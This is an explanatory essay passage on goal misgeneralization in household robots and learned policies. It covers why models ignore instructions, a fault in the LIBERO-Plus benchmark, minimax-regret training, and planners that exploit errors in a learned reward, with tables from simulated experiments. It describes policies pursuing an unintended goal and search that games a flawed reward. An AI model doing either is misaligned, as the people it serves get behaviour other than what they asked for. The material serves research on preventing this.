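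*APT* (2026) gives a short argument for why this matters. Training penalises a robot by −log p, where p is the probability that it gave to the demonstrated action. Let a be the action, v the view and ℓ the instruction. Then the extra loss from ignoring the instruction is, at best,

H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

where H(ℓ | v) measures how uncertain the instruction is to someone who sees only the scene. Suppose 99% of the demonstrations in a flat come with "put the mug in the kitchen" and 1% with "put the mug in the study". H(ℓ | v) is then 0.056, so a robot that ignores the words loses almost nothing. With ten equally common instructions, the limit is 2.30. The paper argues that training tends towards the policy that uses only vision, because it is simpler. An experiment in *LangForce* (2026) fits this account: a model trained without any instructions succeeded on 44.6% of attempts at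 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them.

A household robot therefore needs demonstrations of different errands in the same rooms to learn to follow instructions, because more demonstrations of the same errand won't teach it to. On *MESA* (2026), a benchmark that varies the objects and their positions, random instructions sharply reduced π0.5's success, which suggests that varied scenes force a robot to use the instruction. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) pairs a familiar scene with a new instruction during training. No demonstration exists for such a pair, so the method uses demonstrations of the required skill from elsewhere.

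Fang and colleagues also tried a correction that doesn't retrain the robot model. It compares the movement the robot would make with the instruction, a₁, with the movement it would make without one, a₀, and exaggerates the difference:

a = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀)

An ω of 3 triples the change that the instruction makes to the action, so if the arm would move 10 cm left without the instruction and 8 cm left with it, the corrected movement is 4 cm left. The correction has no effect if the instruction doesn't change the action at all. When a separately trained model supplied a₀, the action without the instruction, π0.5's success on new instructions rose from 13.2% to 21.7%, and the rate at which it did the old task fell from 60.9% to 36.2%.

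The 2025 scores are dated. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a model that scores 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus without extra training. Some of the earlier drops came from a fault in the test. According to *La-JEPA* (2026), the released LIBERO-Plus software added stray text to the instructions in 8,493 of its 10,030 variants. *GenPA* (2026) found that the fault didn't affect the other 1,537, which test rewording. Correcting it raised one model's score by 19.3 points. Scores changed by at most 1.4 points for policies built on vision-language models, the type that Fei and colleagues mostly tested. The fault doesn't affect Fang and colleagues' tests, which use different software. A high LIBERO-Plus score is still weak evidence of instruction following, because none of the benchmark's seven standard changes alters the task the robot is told to do.

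*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes robots that take the opposite shortcut: the instruction triggers a familiar movement even though the object is somewhere else. Such a robot would pass a test with swapped instructions but fail in a flat where someone had moved the mug.

### Choosing training environments by regret

A designer can vary the training environments, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin, but has to know what to vary. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) let the training method find the environments that reveal when a policy is pursuing the wrong goal. The method uses regret, the difference between the best possible return in an environment and the current policy's return there.

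Suppose 1% of the training flats have the kitchen at the west end, and each delivery is worth 1. A policy that always goes east averages 0.99. If training stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best possible, it can stop with this policy. The paper's first theorem generalises this example by showing that a policy that pursues the wrong goal can count as nearly optimal when environments that separate the two goals are rarer than the training tolerance.

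Regret-based training adds an adversary that chooses the environments where the policy's regret is highest. Going east has a regret of 0 in most flats and 1 in flats where the kitchen is in the west, so the adversary keeps choosing those flats until the policy learns to find the kitchen there. By the second theorem, a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret loses at most ε compared with the best policy under any mixture of environments from the set.

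The experiments used three simulated mazes. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner, and agents trained on random levels went to the corner unless at least about 10% of those levels had the cheese elsewhere. Agents trained with any of the regret-based methods tested went to the cheese when that share was 1%, and some of the methods worked at lower shares. The strongest version edits difficult levels to make new ones and computes the best possible return exactly. It was robust in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%.

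An engineer usually can't compute the best return exactly, but can substitute the agent's highest return so far in that level. This underestimates regret if the agent has never done well there. In a maze with keys and chests, the level-editing method with this estimate did worse than using random levels.

The approach also needs a simulator that can produce environments that reveal the wrong goal, and a reward that is correct in those environments. If the engineer's reward is "mug past 7 metres", a policy of going east has no regret in any flat, so nothing leads the adversary to choose a flat with a western kitchen.

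### Replanning with the stored objective

In the western flat, a planner that uses the kitchen program goes west, because it searches for a route that makes the program return true and has no learned tendency to go east. In CoinRun, a planner with the rules of the game and the true reward would go to the coin wherever it was. This is the strongest argument for an explicit objective, but it assumes that the robot stores the objective separately from the policy, that a planner consults it in the new environment, and that the objective is correct there.

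The robot models above don't meet the first premise, and a component that predicts reward isn't enough to meet it. CoinRun's critic predicted reward, but it assigned high value to the wall. An explicit objective also limits the goals a person can give to those its features, symbols or functions can express, whereas a vision-language-action model at least accepts any sentence.

The second premise requires a model of the new environment and enough computing power to search it. LC-RL, for example, completed far fewer tasks in new houses when an ordinary learner replaced the exact planner. Retraining a network on the stored objective is an alternative, but it produces another fixed policy. A network retrained only in the western flat may learn to go west.

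Planning with a learned world model introduces additional errors. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) cites a case in which the true return fell as the search continued, while the predicted return stayed high. *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?* (2026) explains that even a constant error will make a planner that compares predicted positions with a goal miss the goal by the size of the error. For example, if the model always places the mug 10 cm too far east, the robot stops 10 cm too far west.

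More powerful search does not always increase exploitation of a learned model. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found that all the planners overestimated their returns by similar amounts, and it found no evidence that combining a gradient-based optimiser with sampling exploited the model more than sampling alone.

### A strong planner and a slightly wrong objective

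The third premise is the hardest to meet. If an objective comes from demonstrations in which the coin is always at the end of the level, the stored objective may be "reach the end", and the agent will still pursue it when it replans. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that when the reward is biased, a better model of the environment can make matters worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

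Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured this effect in simulated robots. Their planner starts from a policy cloned from recorded behaviour. At each step, it usually generates 256 variations on that policy's plan, scores them with a reward learned from pairwise comparisons, and averages them with more weight on the better ones. "Harder" search puts more of the weight on the top scores. The planner used the true simulator to predict what would happen, which isolates errors in the reward. The table gives returns under the true reward:

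| Task | Reward used for planning | Gentle search | Hard search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah running | True reward | 884 | 980 |
| Cheetah running | Learned from people's comparisons | 480 | 262 |
| Opening a drawer | Learned from 500 synthetic comparisons | 707 | 504 |
| Opening a drawer | Learned from 2,000 | 899 | 948 |
| Sliding a plate | Learned from 500 synthetic comparisons | 950 | 436 |
| Sliding a plate | Learned from 2,000 | 977 | 319 |

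On the cheetah task, the cloned policy scored 412 without planning. Gentle search with the learned reward improved on that score, while hard search did worse. More comparisons made hard search safe for the drawer but not for the plate. With a reward learned from 300 comparisons made by one of the researchers, gentle search opened the drawer in all 20 runs and harder search opened it in none, while the cloned policy opened it in 10 out of 10. Across the experiments, the learned rewards still agreed with 75% to 97% of comparisons they had not trained on, so this kind of accuracy doesn't show that a reward is safe to plan with.

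Bakshi and Bose also derive a limit on the damage. Suppose the planner spreads its weight evenly over the best k of N plans, and the reward's errors have a standard deviation of σ across all N. The true gain over a random choice can then fall short of the predicted gain by at most

σ √(N/k − 1)

Take 256 plans whose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and let σ be 0.5:

| Plans that share the weight | Predicted gain | Largest possible error | Guaranteed gain |
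|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1 | 2.8 | 8.0 | −5.2 |
| Best 4 | 2.5 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
| Best 64 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| All 256 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plan with the highest score has the worst guarantee, because a single large error could have put it on top. Ordinary errors would do less harm than this worst case. If σ is at least the standard deviation of the scores, no choice of weights can guarantee a gain.

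The researchers turned this into a rule for how hard to search and estimated σ from 100 extra comparisons between plans. It was the safest remedy they tested, but on the drawer and plate tasks it kept only 86% to 94% of the cloned policy's return, so the robot would have done better there without planning. The rule also can't detect a bias that the reward shares with the person who makes the extra comparisons.

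### How a fixed policy fails

A fixed policy doesn't search for states where the objective is wrong. A network that has copied ordinary deliveries would still deliver the mug on the wet floor, while a planner with the mistaken +10 for sliding onto the rug paces along the edge. The cloned policy in Bakshi and Bose's experiments had this protection, and it also had the advantage that the drawer stayed where it had been during training. When LIBERO-PRO moved the objects, OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once the displacement exceeded 0.2 units, and π0.5 failed beyond about 0.4.

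Which robot does better therefore depends on whether the change in the environment is larger than the error in the objective. Replanning is clearly better when a kitchen door has moved and the robot has an accurate map and a program that a person has checked. The copied policy may be safer when the reward was learned from a few hundred comparisons and the flat hasn't changed. But copying can also do harm, since the agent that followed the wrong partner did worse than random.

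An engineer can sometimes find the wrong goal by reading the policy, though large robot models are much harder to read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained a small decision tree in a grid where the goal was always in the top right corner. Reading the tree showed, before any test, that the policy depended on that position. When the goal or the lava moved, the agent got stuck. By Shah and colleagues' definition, getting stuck is closer to a capability failure than to pursuing another goal.

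A stored objective can also be used to check a fixed policy. If a network leaves the mug in a western flat's bedroom, the kitchen program returns false, and the robot can report the failure instead of recording a success. Checking the current state doesn't keep the robot off the rug, because the program returns false only once the robot is on it. To stop in time, the robot would need to predict its next few steps and run the program on the predicted states.
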